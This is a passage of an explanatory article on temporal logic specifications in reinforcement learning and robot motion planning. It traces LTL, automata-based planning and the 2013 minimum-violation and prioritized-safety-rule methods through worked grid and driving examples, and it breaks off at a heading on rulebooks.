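# Temporal logic tasks and their rewards in reinforcement learning, and the origin of minimum-violation and prioritized-safety semantics

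## Labelled states, task formulas and temporal logic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it tries to maximize the total. It is easy to choose these rewards badly when a task has several conditions ("reach the loading bay, but stay out of the workshop"). One alternative to choosing them by hand is to write the task as a logical formula and derive the reward from it. The usual logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to state what a program must do over time. Roboticists then adopted it for motion planning, and reinforcement learning researchers followed.

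A path through the environment either satisfies a temporal logic formula or fails it. This works well when some path satisfies the formula, but sometimes none does, for example because every route to the loading bay crosses an area that the robot should avoid. Researchers have proposed two main ways for the agent to act in that case. Under minimum violation, it enters as few unwanted areas as possible. Under prioritized safety, it first keeps out of certain named areas and then limits its other violations. Both approaches use labels on the environment's states, formulas over those labels, and finite-state machines that keep track of a formula while the agent moves.

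### The environment and its labels

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability τ(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it assigns one action to each state.

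If a path earns the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action a in s and follows π from then on. One equation ties the two together:

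Q^π(s, a) = Σ τ(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′)], summed over all next states s′.

An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can use it to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Many learning algorithms estimate this function from experience, without being given τ.

A labelled MDP has two further parts: a set of atomic propositions, which are plain statements such as "the robot is in the workshop", and a labelling function L, which gives for each state the set of propositions that are true there. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, used this model for planning, and Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, used it for learning. A grid of ten cells is enough to show how it works:

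| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **top (t)** | empty | B | empty | B | empty |
| **bottom (b)** | start | A | A | A | C |

The agent begins in cell b1 and moves up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The propositions are A, B and C, with L(b2) = {A}, L(b5) = {C} and L(b1) = ∅, the empty set. A region is a connected set of states that share the same non-empty label. This grid has four regions: the three connected cells of A, two separate cells of B, and C. Two routes from the start to C will come up repeatedly. The low road runs along the bottom row, takes four moves and crosses A. The high road goes up, along the top row and down, takes six moves and crosses B twice.

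Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering C, which ends the episode, and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The low road then has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the high road a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. The best policy takes the low road through A, because the reward doesn't depend on the labels along the way and the shorter path has the higher return.

A path produces a word, which is the sequence of labels of the states it passes through. The low road produces ∅ {A} {A} {A} {C} and the high road ∅ ∅ {B} ∅ {B} ∅ {C}. Under the convention of Leahy and colleagues, the environment emits a label only when the label changes, so the second and third cells of A count as ∅. Dropping the empty labels then leaves A, C for the low road and B, B, C for the high road. This shorter list is the natural one for counting how many regions an agent has entered.

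### Boolean task formulas

The simplest way to state a task over labels is a Boolean task formula, built from propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Leahy and colleagues judge a path by its last non-empty label: the path satisfies the formula if that label makes the formula true. They paraphrase this as ending in a region with the right label. (The two are not quite the same. A path that enters C and then steps up to the empty cell t5 still has C as its last non-empty label. The paraphrase is the more useful reading.)

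Here is how the formula C ∧ ¬A, "C and not A", fares on five paths.

| Path | Labels in order | C ∧ ¬A |
|---|---|---|
| low road to C | A, C | true |
| high road to C | B, B, C | true |
| from t5 straight down into C | C | true |
| from the start into A, then stop | A | false |
| low road to C, then one step back | A, C, A | false |

In the first row, the agent crossed the whole of A and still satisfied "not A", because the formula applies only to the place where the path ends, and C does not have the label A. The negation could exclude only a region labelled both A and C. This grid has no such region, so exactly the same paths satisfy C ∧ ¬A and C. Someone who writes "C and not A" for a robot probably also wants it to avoid A on the way. A Boolean formula cannot express that requirement under this reading, because only the last label counts. Either something else, such as the reward, has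 to express it, or the formula needs a notion of time.

### Linear temporal logic

Program verification had a similar difficulty in the 1970s. The classical method treated a program as a function that starts, computes and halts. A program was correct if its final output stood in the right relation to its input. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this leaves out operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is a malfunction and what matters is how they behave while running. He reduced the main notions of correctness to two. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, for instance that two processes never occupy their critical sections at once. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow later, for instance that the system will grant every request.

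To express these, Pnueli borrowed a fragment of tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic, with two operators: F, "at some time from now on", and G, "at all times from now on". The requirement on the operating system becomes G(request → F grant). Earlier work had used formulas with explicit clock variables, but he thought these too powerful for the purpose because they obscured which properties of time a proof needed. He also showed that eventualities of this kind are decidable for systems with finitely many states, so an algorithm can always determine whether they hold. His general definition of a system required only states, transitions and an initial state, and he listed robot-driving programs among the things it covered. Lamport (1990), in *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, called the logic "simple and elegant".

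LTL as researchers now use it has two more operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give the standard definition. The constant "true" and every proposition are formulas, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ, X φ and φ U ψ. Their meaning depends on an infinite word w = w₀w₁w₂…, in which each letter is a set of propositions:

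- w satisfies a proposition p if p is in the first letter, w₀.
- w satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ, and φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both; "or" works in the same way.
- w satisfies X φ if the word without its first letter, w₁w₂…, satisfies φ.
- w satisfies φ U ψ if ψ holds from some position j onwards in this sense, that is, w_jw_{j+1}… satisfies ψ, and φ holds at every position before j.

The two older operators can be defined from these: F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. Operators can also be nested. G F C requires the agent to visit C infinitely often, which suits a patrol, while F G C requires it to enter C at some point and then stay there forever.

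The task "reach C, never enter A" is the formula F C ∧ G ¬A. Evaluating it on the two roads requires infinite words, so we assume the agent stays in C after it arrives, by pushing against the wall.

The low road gives the word ∅ {A} {A} {A} {C} {C} {C} …. In this word, F C is true because C appears at position 4, but G ¬A is false because A appears at position 1, so the word fails the formula. The high road gives ∅ ∅ {B} ∅ {B} ∅ {C} {C} …. Here F C is true because C appears at position 6, and G ¬A is true because A never appears, so the word satisfies the formula. The two visits to B make no difference because the formula does not mention B. LTL therefore distinguishes two paths that C ∧ ¬A could not.

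A similar formula, (¬A) U C, means "no A until C". Both roads receive the same verdicts under it as under F C ∧ G ¬A, but an agent that takes the high road to C and later enters A satisfies (¬A) U C and fails F C ∧ G ¬A. When people describe a task in natural language, they rarely make clear which of the two they mean.

Some robotics papers leave out the "next" operator. In *A Fully Automated Framework for Control of Linear Systems from LTL Specifications* (Kloetzer and Belta, 2006), the robot moves continuously and the word gains a letter only when the set of true propositions changes. "At the next step" therefore has no fixed duration, and Kloetzer and Belta did not need the operator's extra expressive power.

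### Safety, liveness, and words that end

The formula F C ∧ G ¬A combines a safety property with a liveness property. G ¬A is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a word violates it, some finite beginning of the word already proves the violation. For the low road, the first two letters, ∅ {A}, are enough, whatever the agent does later. F C is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning can prove a violation, because the agent might still reach C on the next move. An agent that shuttles between b1 and t1 for ever violates F C, but an observer could not establish this at any point during the run.

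A finite path can show that F C holds by reaching C, but it can never show that G ¬A holds while the agent keeps moving. For the patrol task, G F C, a finite path can establish neither success nor failure. These limits are awkward for a learning agent, which has only finite experience to learn from.

In many reinforcement learning tasks, episodes end, so their words are finite. When an episode ends, the formula F C ∧ G ¬A is true if C occurs somewhere in the word and A does not, and false otherwise. Alternatively, a path that stops can be treated as repeating its last letter for ever, as in the examples above. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning*, did something close to this in a planner for a robot that could halt at will. Kloetzer and Belta rejected this approach for their own systems because drift may carry the vehicle onwards when the plan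 requires it to stay put.

### Automata that track a formula

Checking a formula against a whole word after the fact is of little help to an agent in the middle of a path. It needs a running record of what it has done and what it still owes, and an automaton supplies one. An automaton has a finite set of states, one or more initial states, some accepting states, and transitions that tell it which state to enter when it reads a given letter. For F C ∧ G ¬A three states are enough:

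| Current state | Next letter contains A | Next letter contains C but not A | Next letter contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: C still to come | q₂ | q₁ | q₀ |
| q₁: C reached (accepting) | q₂ | q₁ | q₁ |
| q₂: A entered | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

In the automaton's diagram, state q₀ has a loop for letters with neither A nor C, and an arrow marked "C, no A" to the accepting state q₁. Arrows marked "A" lead from both q₀ and q₁ to q₂, which has no exit. The trap state q₂ represents the safety half of the formula, and the arrow into q₁ represents the liveness half.

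A finite automaton accepts a finite word if some run over the word, meaning the sequence of states the automaton passes through as it reads, ends in an accepting state. A Büchi automaton has the same parts but accepts an infinite word if some run over it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The table can describe either kind of automaton. On the infinite low-road word, the run enters q₂ at the second letter and stays there, so it never visits q₁. On the high-road word, the run stays in q₀ for six letters, moves to q₁ on reading C, and remains there.

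Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it, and standard programs perform the translation. The number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the number of operators in the formula. In *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2010) did not consider this a practical obstacle, since the formulas people write for robots tend to be short.

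The automaton has no information about the map, and the map has none about the task. The product combines them. Its states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. Whenever the agent moves to a new cell, the automaton reads that cell's label and both halves of the pair change together. (This is the convention of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues; Smith and colleagues read the label of the cell that the agent leaves, which shifts the run by one step and alters no verdict.) On the grid, the product begins like this:

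- The initial state is (b1, q₀). Moving right leads into A and gives (b2, q₂). Moving up gives (t1, q₀).
- From (t1, q₀), moving right gives (t2, q₀), since B does not affect the automaton. Moving down from there gives (b2, q₂).
- Continuing right along the top row, the agent passes (t3, q₀) and (t4, q₀) and comes to (t5, q₀).
- From (t5, q₀), moving down gives (b5, q₁), which is accepting. Pushing against the wall leads back to (b5, q₁), so the agent can visit an accepting state for ever.

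The agent can reach 23 of the 30 possible pairs, and several cells appear in more than one of them. For example, the cell t5 appears as (t5, q₀) when the agent has not yet visited C, as (t5, q₁) when it has, and as (t5, q₂) when the task has failed. A reward or policy defined on cells alone could not distinguish these situations, but one defined on the product can.

Finding a satisfying path is now a graph search. The grid has a path that satisfies the formula exactly when the product has an accepting state that the agent can reach from the start and then return to. Such a path is a lasso, a finite prefix followed by a loop that repeats for ever. Nested depth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds one in time proportional to the size of the product, according to *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013).

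### Planning with the product before 2013

Model checkers, which verify software against temporal formulas, use this construction to find errors. They build the automaton for the negated formula, so a lasso in the product is an execution that violates the specification. Robot planners adapted the method by building the automaton for the task itself and using the lasso as the plan. Kloetzer and Belta trace the idea of using temporal logic for mobile robots to a 1995 paper by Antoniotti and Mishra on locomotion controllers.

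In an early example, Fainekos and colleagues divided a polygonal floor plan with holes into 98 triangles and gave a simulated robot the task of visiting four areas in any order. The automaton had 16 states, which equals the number of possible sets of areas already visited, and the product had 1,569 states. Their algorithm searches the product breadth-first for a shortest route to an accepting part, then assigns each triangle a controller that drives the robot across the correct edge. If no such route exists, the algorithm returns "false".

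Kloetzer and Belta extended the method to vehicles with linear dynamics and limited control. In their main example, the vehicle had to visit three regions in order, infinitely often, while avoiding three obstacles. The map had 33 pieces, the automaton had 9 states, and the search took about 11 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. They acknowledged that a task may still be possible when their program finds no solution. The program considers only whole pieces of the map as starting points and only one simple family of controllers, and its test for moves between pieces is sufficient but not necessary. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, handled robots that must react to sensor readings, with a guarantee for a stated class of environments.

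Other researchers looked for the best plan that satisfies the formula. Smith and colleagues had a robot gather and upload data on a network of roads, and minimized the longest time between uploads in the long run. Ding and colleagues did something similar for MDPs with known transition probabilities, where a policy satisfies a formula only with some probability. Suppose that on the grid every action fails one time in five and the agent slides down instead. On the high road it must make three moves to the right directly above A, so even the best policy satisfies F C ∧ G ¬A with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Some Büchi automata also have to guess. The one for F G C, for example, must guess when the agent has entered C for good. A planner that knows the whole path can guess correctly, but it can't know the path in advance when moves are random. Ding and colleagues therefore used deterministic Rabin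 automata, which never guess but have a more complicated acceptance rule. Later work on learning often used limit-deterministic automata, which restrict where guessing can occur.

Both of these optimizing methods assume that the task can be done. Smith and colleagues assume at least one satisfying run, and Ding and colleagues assume a policy that succeeds with probability 1, which the slippery grid does not have. Fainekos and colleagues allow for an empty product, but they attributed it to logical inconsistencies in the formula because their robot could reach every cell. The layout of the map can also make the product empty. On the grid, adding "never enter B" to the task gives the formula F C ∧ G ¬A ∧ G ¬B. The formula is consistent, and an agent that started in t5 could satisfy it in one move, but no path from b1 does, since A and B together cut the grid in two. Tůmová and colleagues wrote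 that the planners of this period find a strategy that satisfies the specification if one exists, and otherwise "report failure". For the agent in b1, they would only report failure, whether the least bad route crosses one forbidden region or twenty.

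## The 2013 papers on planning when not every rule can be kept

Tůmová and colleagues argued that a planner should rank its rules. In their example, a parked car blocks the lane. A human driver would cross into the other lane, pass the car and move back, but a planner whose formula includes "stay in the right lane" would only report failure. Avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to the lane, and a car may break the lane rule for a while if it has no other way to reach its destination. They also cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which let a robot disobey an order when a human life is in danger.

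Their paper and two others from 2013 set out what researchers now call minimum-violation planning. All three came from Jana Tůmová, who was finishing her doctorate at Masaryk University in Brno, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included Sertac Karaman, Emilio Frazzoli and Daniela Rus. The paper with the parked car scores a path by the formulas it satisfies, while the other two measure how much of the path breaks each rule.

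### Earlier responses to an infeasible mission

Researchers already had several ways of dealing with a specification that a robot could not satisfy. Some looked for the cause. Cimatti and colleagues isolated the fragments that made a specification unrealizable, and Raman and Kress-Gazit checked whether the problem was limited to one model of the robot. Fainekos, later with Kim and Sankaranarayanan, revised the specification, searching for one close to the original that the robot could satisfy. Hauser looked for the smallest set of constraints that a robot would have to give up. On the ten-cell grid, if each region counts as one constraint, the robot would give up only the constraint on A, since the high road would take it through two regions of B.

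Tůmová and colleagues considered a 2011 paper by Damm and Finkbeiner the closest to their own. Damm and Finkbeiner ordered the formulas and looked for the largest m such that some strategy satisfies the first m, whatever the environment does. If the third formula is impossible, the strategy gets no credit for the fourth, however easy it is. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1998) had avoided this by attaching a reward to each of several Büchi automata. In a Markov decision process, they maximized the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the probability of earning it. Their algorithm uses linear programming and takes time exponential in the size of the automata.

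### A reward for each satisfied formula

Tůmová and colleagues kept the rewards but dropped the probabilities. Their robot moves through a labelled transition system, which resembles a labelled MDP except that every move has a certain outcome. The mission is a list of LTL formulas φ₁, …, φₙ, each with a reward rew(φᵢ), and the reward of a path τ is

Rew(τ) = Σ rew(φᵢ), summed over the formulas that τ satisfies.

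The planner looks for a path with the highest total reward. By choosing the rewards, the user decides whether satisfying some formulas can compensate for failing others. To prevent compensation, Tůmová and colleagues suggest rew(φᵢ) = 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With four formulas, the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each is larger than the sum of those after it. In general, the rewards after φᵢ add up to 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1, so a path that satisfies φᵢ beats any path that fails it if both satisfy the same earlier formulas. This is a lexicographic order, which compares two paths by the first formula and moves on to the next only if they tie.

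On the grid, suppose the list is "reach C", "never enter A", "never enter B" and "after reaching C, return to the start". An agent that takes the high road both ways earns 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. Taking the low road both ways earns 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, and staying at the start earns 4 + 2 = 6, so the agent takes the high road and comes back. Damm and Finkbeiner's criterion would stop after the second formula because no path satisfies the first three, so the return trip would not count.

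The order of the list matters because, in this formulation, the goal is one of several formulas that the best plan may violate. If the user puts the two bans first, staying at the start earns 8 + 4 = 12 and the high road earns only 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, so the best plan is to stay at the start.

An obvious way to find the best path is to take each subset of the formulas, build an automaton for it and search the product, which can require 2ⁿ searches. Tůmová and colleagues do it with one search of a single weighted automaton, an automaton whose transitions carry numbers:

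1. The program translates each formula into a Büchi automaton and lets all n automata read the same word side by side. Each has to keep running after its formula has failed, if necessary in a trap state.
2. It makes copies of this combined machine and arranges them in layers, numbered from 0 to n. Only the states in layer 0 are accepting.
3. A run can move from layer 0 to any layer j, and this transition carries the weight rew(φⱼ). It can leave layer j only after the automaton for φⱼ has met its acceptance condition. It then moves either to a higher layer, with that formula's reward, or back to layer 0.

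Suppose a run repeats the same round trip forever. For each layer on its route, the corresponding automaton accepts infinitely often, so the word satisfies that layer's formula. The run skips the layers of the formulas that fail, so the weight of one round trip is the sum of the rewards for the satisfied formulas. Because a run can skip any combination of layers, this one automaton covers every subset of the formulas.

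The program combines the weighted automaton with the map into a product P and looks for the lasso whose loop has the highest weight. A modified nested depth-first search does this in time proportional to |P| log |P|, where |P| is the product's size. The log |P| factor, which is absent from the ordinary search, comes from sorting the candidate states. The product can still be exponentially large.

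Replacing 2ⁿ searches with one reduces the work by less than a factor of 2ⁿ, because most subsets are small and have small automata. For eight formulas with two operators each, the 256 separate products together are about 4.5 times the size of the single product under the paper's worst-case bounds. The method saves more on "eventually" and "infinitely often" formulas than on bans such as "never enter A", which need a trap state that enlarges the weighted automaton.

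The test case was a simulated rescue in which seven enemy targets guarded three captured units. Two unmanned aircraft could destroy targets, and a ground vehicle collected the units. Each rescue was worth 10, as was each of two conditions on the order of pick-up, and each vehicle that got home was worth 1. Three of the targets could be destroyed only by crashing an aircraft into them. One of these guarded the first unit and the other two guarded the second, so freeing both units would have taken three crashes, and there were only two aircraft. The program's plan freed the first and third units and lost one aircraft. All three vehicles together were worth only 3, so the planner would never give up a rescue to save them, even though the rewards were not powers of two.

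Rewards of this kind handle "never" rules poorly. A path that cuts across one corner of A violates G ¬A, and so does a path that spends an hour there. Both lose the same reward, so once the rule is broken, the planner gains no reward by leaving A quickly.

### The level of unsafety

In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) took up a version of the driver's problem in which the robot must get from its start to its destination. Every other requirement is a safety rule, and the planner should break only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time.

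To make "how much" precise, they imagine deleting the offending parts of the path. Let vanish(w, I) be the word that remains after erasing the letters of w at the positions in a set I. The level of unsafety of w for a rule ψ with weight ϖ(ψ) is

λ(w, ψ) = min |I| · ϖ(ψ), over all sets I for which vanish(w, I) satisfies ψ.

The level of unsafety is the smallest number of steps that must be removed for the path to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight, so it is 0 for a path that already obeys the rule. Tůmová's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning*, gives an example in which a robot passes through regions 1, 4, 3, 5, 3 and 2 in that order. The rule "never enter region 3" has weight 1, and two visits must be removed, so the level is 2. The rule "enter region 4 only after region 5" has weight 3, and removing the one visit to region 4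 is enough, so the level is 3.

The user sorts the rules into priority classes Ψ₁, …, Ψₙ. The planner adds up the levels of the individual rules within each class, lists the totals as (λ(w, Ψ₁), …, λ(w, Ψₙ)), and compares two paths' lists lexicographically. Rules can therefore compensate for one another, according to their weights, only within a class. *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications* (Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule in a higher class as "infinitely more important" than one in a lower class.

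Counting steps suits a rule such as "never enter the left lane", but the time spent there matters for a rule such as "do not stay in the left lane". Tůmová adds a second version, which multiplies each erased step by its length or duration, and lets the user choose a version for each rule. Suppose a car has three ways past an obstruction, and the sidewalk rule ranks above the left-lane rule. Both rules have weight 1, and the planner measures violations in seconds.

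| Path | Time on sidewalk | Time in left lane | Level of unsafety | Reward if each unbroken rule earns 2 or 1 | Violation time with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 6 s | (0, 6) | 2 | 6 |
| Second | 1 s | 0 s | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0 s | 4 s | (0, 4) | 2 | 4 |

The comparison starts with the sidewalk entries, which are 0, 1 and 0. This eliminates the second path, even though it breaks the rules for only one second in total. Of the other two, the third path is better because its left-lane entry is 4 seconds, while the first path's is 6.

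The last two columns show that simpler scores fail to rank the paths correctly. If each rule is a formula that earns a reward when the path never breaks it, the first and third paths tie at 2, because six seconds in the left lane count the same as four. If the planner multiplies sidewalk time by 2 and adds left-lane time, it chooses the second path, which takes the car onto the sidewalk. Powers of two produce a lexicographic order only when each rule has two outcomes, kept or broken. With durations, the sidewalk weight would have to be greater than 4 in this example, and no fixed weight is large enough for every case, because the time in the left lane can be arbitrarily long and the time on the sidewalk arbitrarily short.

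A car that follows this order strictly will drive in the left lane for an hour to avoid touching an empty sidewalk for a tenth of a second. A user who finds this absurd can put both rules in one class and weight them, but must then decide how many seconds of one violation equal one second of the other.

### Finding the least-violating path

The definition takes a minimum over all sets of deletions, which are too many to check one by one. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues turn the problem into a shortest-path search by adding transitions to the automaton of each rule. The original automaton for "never enter A" has a single state with a loop for letters that do not contain A, and no transition for letters that do. The new version adds a loop for letters that contain A, and taking that loop adds the rule's weight to the length of the path. Larger automata get such loops at every state.

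A loop keeps the automaton in the same state when it reads a letter, as if the letter had vanished. The new automaton therefore accepts every word, and the lowest total weight of an accepting run on a word equals the word's level of unsafety. Tůmová proves this by induction on the number of letters that have to vanish.

The program then combines the automata of all the rules with the map. Each step in the product has a list of weights, one for each priority class, followed by the distance travelled. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the best route by comparing these lists lexicographically. It remains correct because no weight is negative and adding the same list to two others never reverses their order. The running time is again proportional to |P| log |P|, but every rule that needs more than one state multiplies the size of the product.

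On the grid, with the ban on A ranked above the ban on B, the low road gives (3, 0, 4), for three steps in A, none in B, and four moves. The high road gives (0, 2, 6), and the agent takes it because it avoids A. With the ranking reversed, the low road gives (0, 3, 4) and the high road gives (2, 0, 6), so the agent takes the low road. It reaches C in both cases.

Tůmová describes six tests on a simulated street map of 240 cells with three parallel roads. The car can face in four directions, which makes 960 states. The rule against driving on the sidewalk is in the higher-priority class, and the rule against facing the wrong way is in the lower one. Both have weight 1. Each class also has a rule against weaving, with weight 3, which requires a car that returns to its proper place to stay there for at least four steps.

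| Obstacles | Sidewalk class | Direction class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One lane blocked on two of the three roads | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| One obstacle on each road | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Two roads closed, two nearby obstacles on the third | 0 | 7 | 32 |
| Every route requires the sidewalk | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| A different layout, again requiring the sidewalk | 3 | 1 | 20 |

In the second test, the car drove ten units further rather than change lanes. In the fourth, it stayed in the wrong lane past both obstacles instead of weaving between them. In the last, distance broke a tie. The car could have rejoined its original road for a cost of (3, 1, 22), but it joined the next one instead because that route was two units shorter.

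The definition also has an odd effect under the weaving rule, where the penalty grows as the car comes closer to obeying and drops to zero once it obeys. The lowest-penalty way to repair a weaving path is to erase the short stay in the proper lane, which joins the two stretches of bad driving into one. A stay of one step therefore has a penalty of 3, two steps 6 and three steps 9, while a stay of four steps has none.

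The product had 24,000 states. Building it took about 8 minutes on a laptop, and searching it took another 1 to 20 minutes, which would be far too slow for a moving car. The map was also made of square cells, but real cars do not move from cell to cell.

### Continuous motion and the MVRRT* algorithm

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the method to vehicles whose motion follows a differential equation. A trajectory now produces a list of labels with a duration for each. If the program represents it as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, and Δ(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is the time from one state to the next, the level of unsafety for a rule ψ becomes

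λ = min Σ Δ(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) · ϖ(ψ), summed over i in I,

where I again ranges over the sets of positions whose removal makes the word satisfy ψ. The planner has three objectives in strict order: reach the goal, minimize the level of unsafety, and minimize travel time.

The states along a trajectory are sample points chosen by the program, so a stretch of left lane may contain three of them or thirty, regardless of how the car drives. An operation called "destutter" therefore merges consecutive repeated labels, so that A, A, A becomes A. Like Kloetzer and Belta, Reyes Castro and colleagues do not use the "next" operator. Each connection between two samples may change the label at most once, which ensures that the merged list matches the labels along the real trajectory.

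Merging labels makes the durations essential. On the grid, the low road has one A after merging and the high road has two Bs. If both bans are in the same class with weight 1 and the planner counts labels, the low road wins by 1 to 2. If it counts time, with one second per cell, the high road wins by 2 to 3. (When Leahy and colleagues applied the name "minimum violation" to learned tasks in 2023, they counted labels.)

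Measuring how long a rule is broken makes no sense for some rules, such as a ban on crossing the centre line. Reyes Castro and colleagues make each letter a pair of labels, one for the start of a movement and one for its end, so that a rule can refer to the change from the right lane to the left. The planner penalizes such a crossing once, however long the movement takes.

Their printed definition also lets an added, penalized transition lead from any state of the automaton to any other, not only back to the same state. This makes no difference for their four road rules, because each automaton has only one state, but it gives the wrong total for larger automata. Suppose the rule is "enter region 4 only after region 5", with weight 1, and a robot enters region 4 three times without ever visiting region 5. All three visits must be deleted to satisfy the rule, so the level of unsafety is 3.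 With transitions between any two states, the automaton could jump to the state that means "region 5 visited" on the first visit, for a penalty of 1, and the other two visits would add no penalty. The added transitions in Tůmová's thesis avoid this error because they only loop back to the same state.

Their algorithm, MVRRT* (minimum-violation RRT*), builds on RRT*, a motion planner that grows a tree of trajectories by random sampling and keeps improving it. Each round goes as follows:

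1. The program draws a random vehicle state s.
2. It finds the earlier samples within a radius of γ(log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. The radius shrinks as the samples become denser.
3. It computes the fastest trajectory from each of these neighbours to s and discards any that hits an obstacle.
4. It adds s to the product, once for each state that the rule automata could be in on arrival.
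5. For each of these new product states, it selects the predecessor that gives the lowest level of unsafety from the start, and breaks ties by travel time.
6. It checks whether any neighbour would do better with a route through s, and reconnects those that would.

The program doesn't build the whole product in advance, and once it has reached the goal, it always has a best trajectory found so far. Reyes Castro and colleagues show that this trajectory converges to the optimal one with probability 1 as the number of samples goes to infinity, provided that γ is large enough for the size of the space. They only sketch the proof, which follows the one for RRT*. Each round takes time proportional to m² log n, where m reflects the size of the combined rule automaton. The theorem doesn't bound how far the trajectory is from the optimum after a finite number of samples.

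### Simulations and a golf cart

In the simulations, a car with constant speed and a limited turning circle drove through a small road network with fixed obstacles. The rules had three priority classes. The highest prohibited driving on the sidewalk, and the second prohibited crossing a solid centre line. The lowest prohibited both driving in the wrong direction (weight 1) and crossing a dotted line (weight 10).

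With no rules, the car took a shortcut over the sidewalk and finished in 88.3 units of time. With the sidewalk and direction rules, it took 122.3 units and had a level of unsafety of 46.4, all from driving on the wrong side past two obstacles, and it returned to its own lane between them. Reyes Castro and colleagues then added the dotted-line rule, which raised that route's level of unsafety to 87.4. The planner instead chose a route that stayed in the wrong lane until the car had passed both obstacles, with a level of 84.1. The car spent longer on the wrong side but crossed the line less often. The planner could trade one violation for the other because both rules belong to the same class.

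In two further tests, the solution improved with more computing time. In the first, the level of unsafety was (0, 0, 28.3) after 60 seconds. By 120 seconds the program had found a long detour, with a travel time of 215.8, that broke the direction rule only slightly, for a level of (0, 0, 1.6). In the second, the car's route initially crossed a solid line twice, for a level of (0, 2, 48.1). Within five minutes the program had found a route that crossed only once, for a level of (0, 1, 25.17).

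They also ran the algorithm on a golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. The cart had a map of the lanes and sidewalks and detected obstacles with two laser range finders. To save time, the program dropped the parts of the tree that the cart could no longer reach. The cart drove at about 10 km/h, moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car, and returned to its own lane, even though the road curved and staying in the oncoming lane would have been shorter. This was a demonstration, without statistics on repeated runs. The program stopped sampling when the level of unsafety barely changed from one round to the next. That rule was rather optimistic, because a much better route can still turn up late, as the drop from 28.3 to 1.6 in the simulation shows.

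### What these planners assume

All three papers assume a known model in which each action has only one possible outcome. The obstacles in the simulations do not move, and both Tůmová and colleagues and Tůmová's thesis leave changing environments to future work. If actions could fail, the same route could lead to different levels of unsafety. The 2013 definitions give the planner no way to compare, for example, a small chance of driving on the sidewalk with the certainty of a detour through the left lane.

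The two papers on safety rules also assume that the robot can reach its goal by some path, even if it must break every rule. This holds for C on the grid. It fails for a car completely enclosed by obstacles, because Reyes Castro and colleagues treat obstacles as impassable, not as a rule of the highest class, so the planner never produces a path with a collision. The goal must also be a destination. Tůmová lists patrols and other continuing missions among the tasks that the rule-based method does not yet cover.

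Later work applied these ideas to planning for cars. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, revised the measure of violation, and a later survey by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues noted that all the traffic rules in the MVRRT* examples fit a simpler class of formulas. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps the lexicographic order but uses a logic for real-valued signals such as speed and distance. An ordinary planner first searches for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if no such trajectory exists, perhaps because another driver has broken the rules or the rules are too strict. Since the car then breaks a rule on purpose, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automatic verification system approve the manoeuvre.

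## Rules ranked by priority, from 2019

The 2013 work took the ranking of the rules as given and left open who should supply it. Its planners were also too slow for a moving car, which has to replan whenever another driver does something unexpected, because the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the rules. A 2019 paper dealt mainly with the ranking, and a 2020 paper with the speed. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli worked on both papers. Frazzoli had also been part of the 2013 group.

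### Rulebooks

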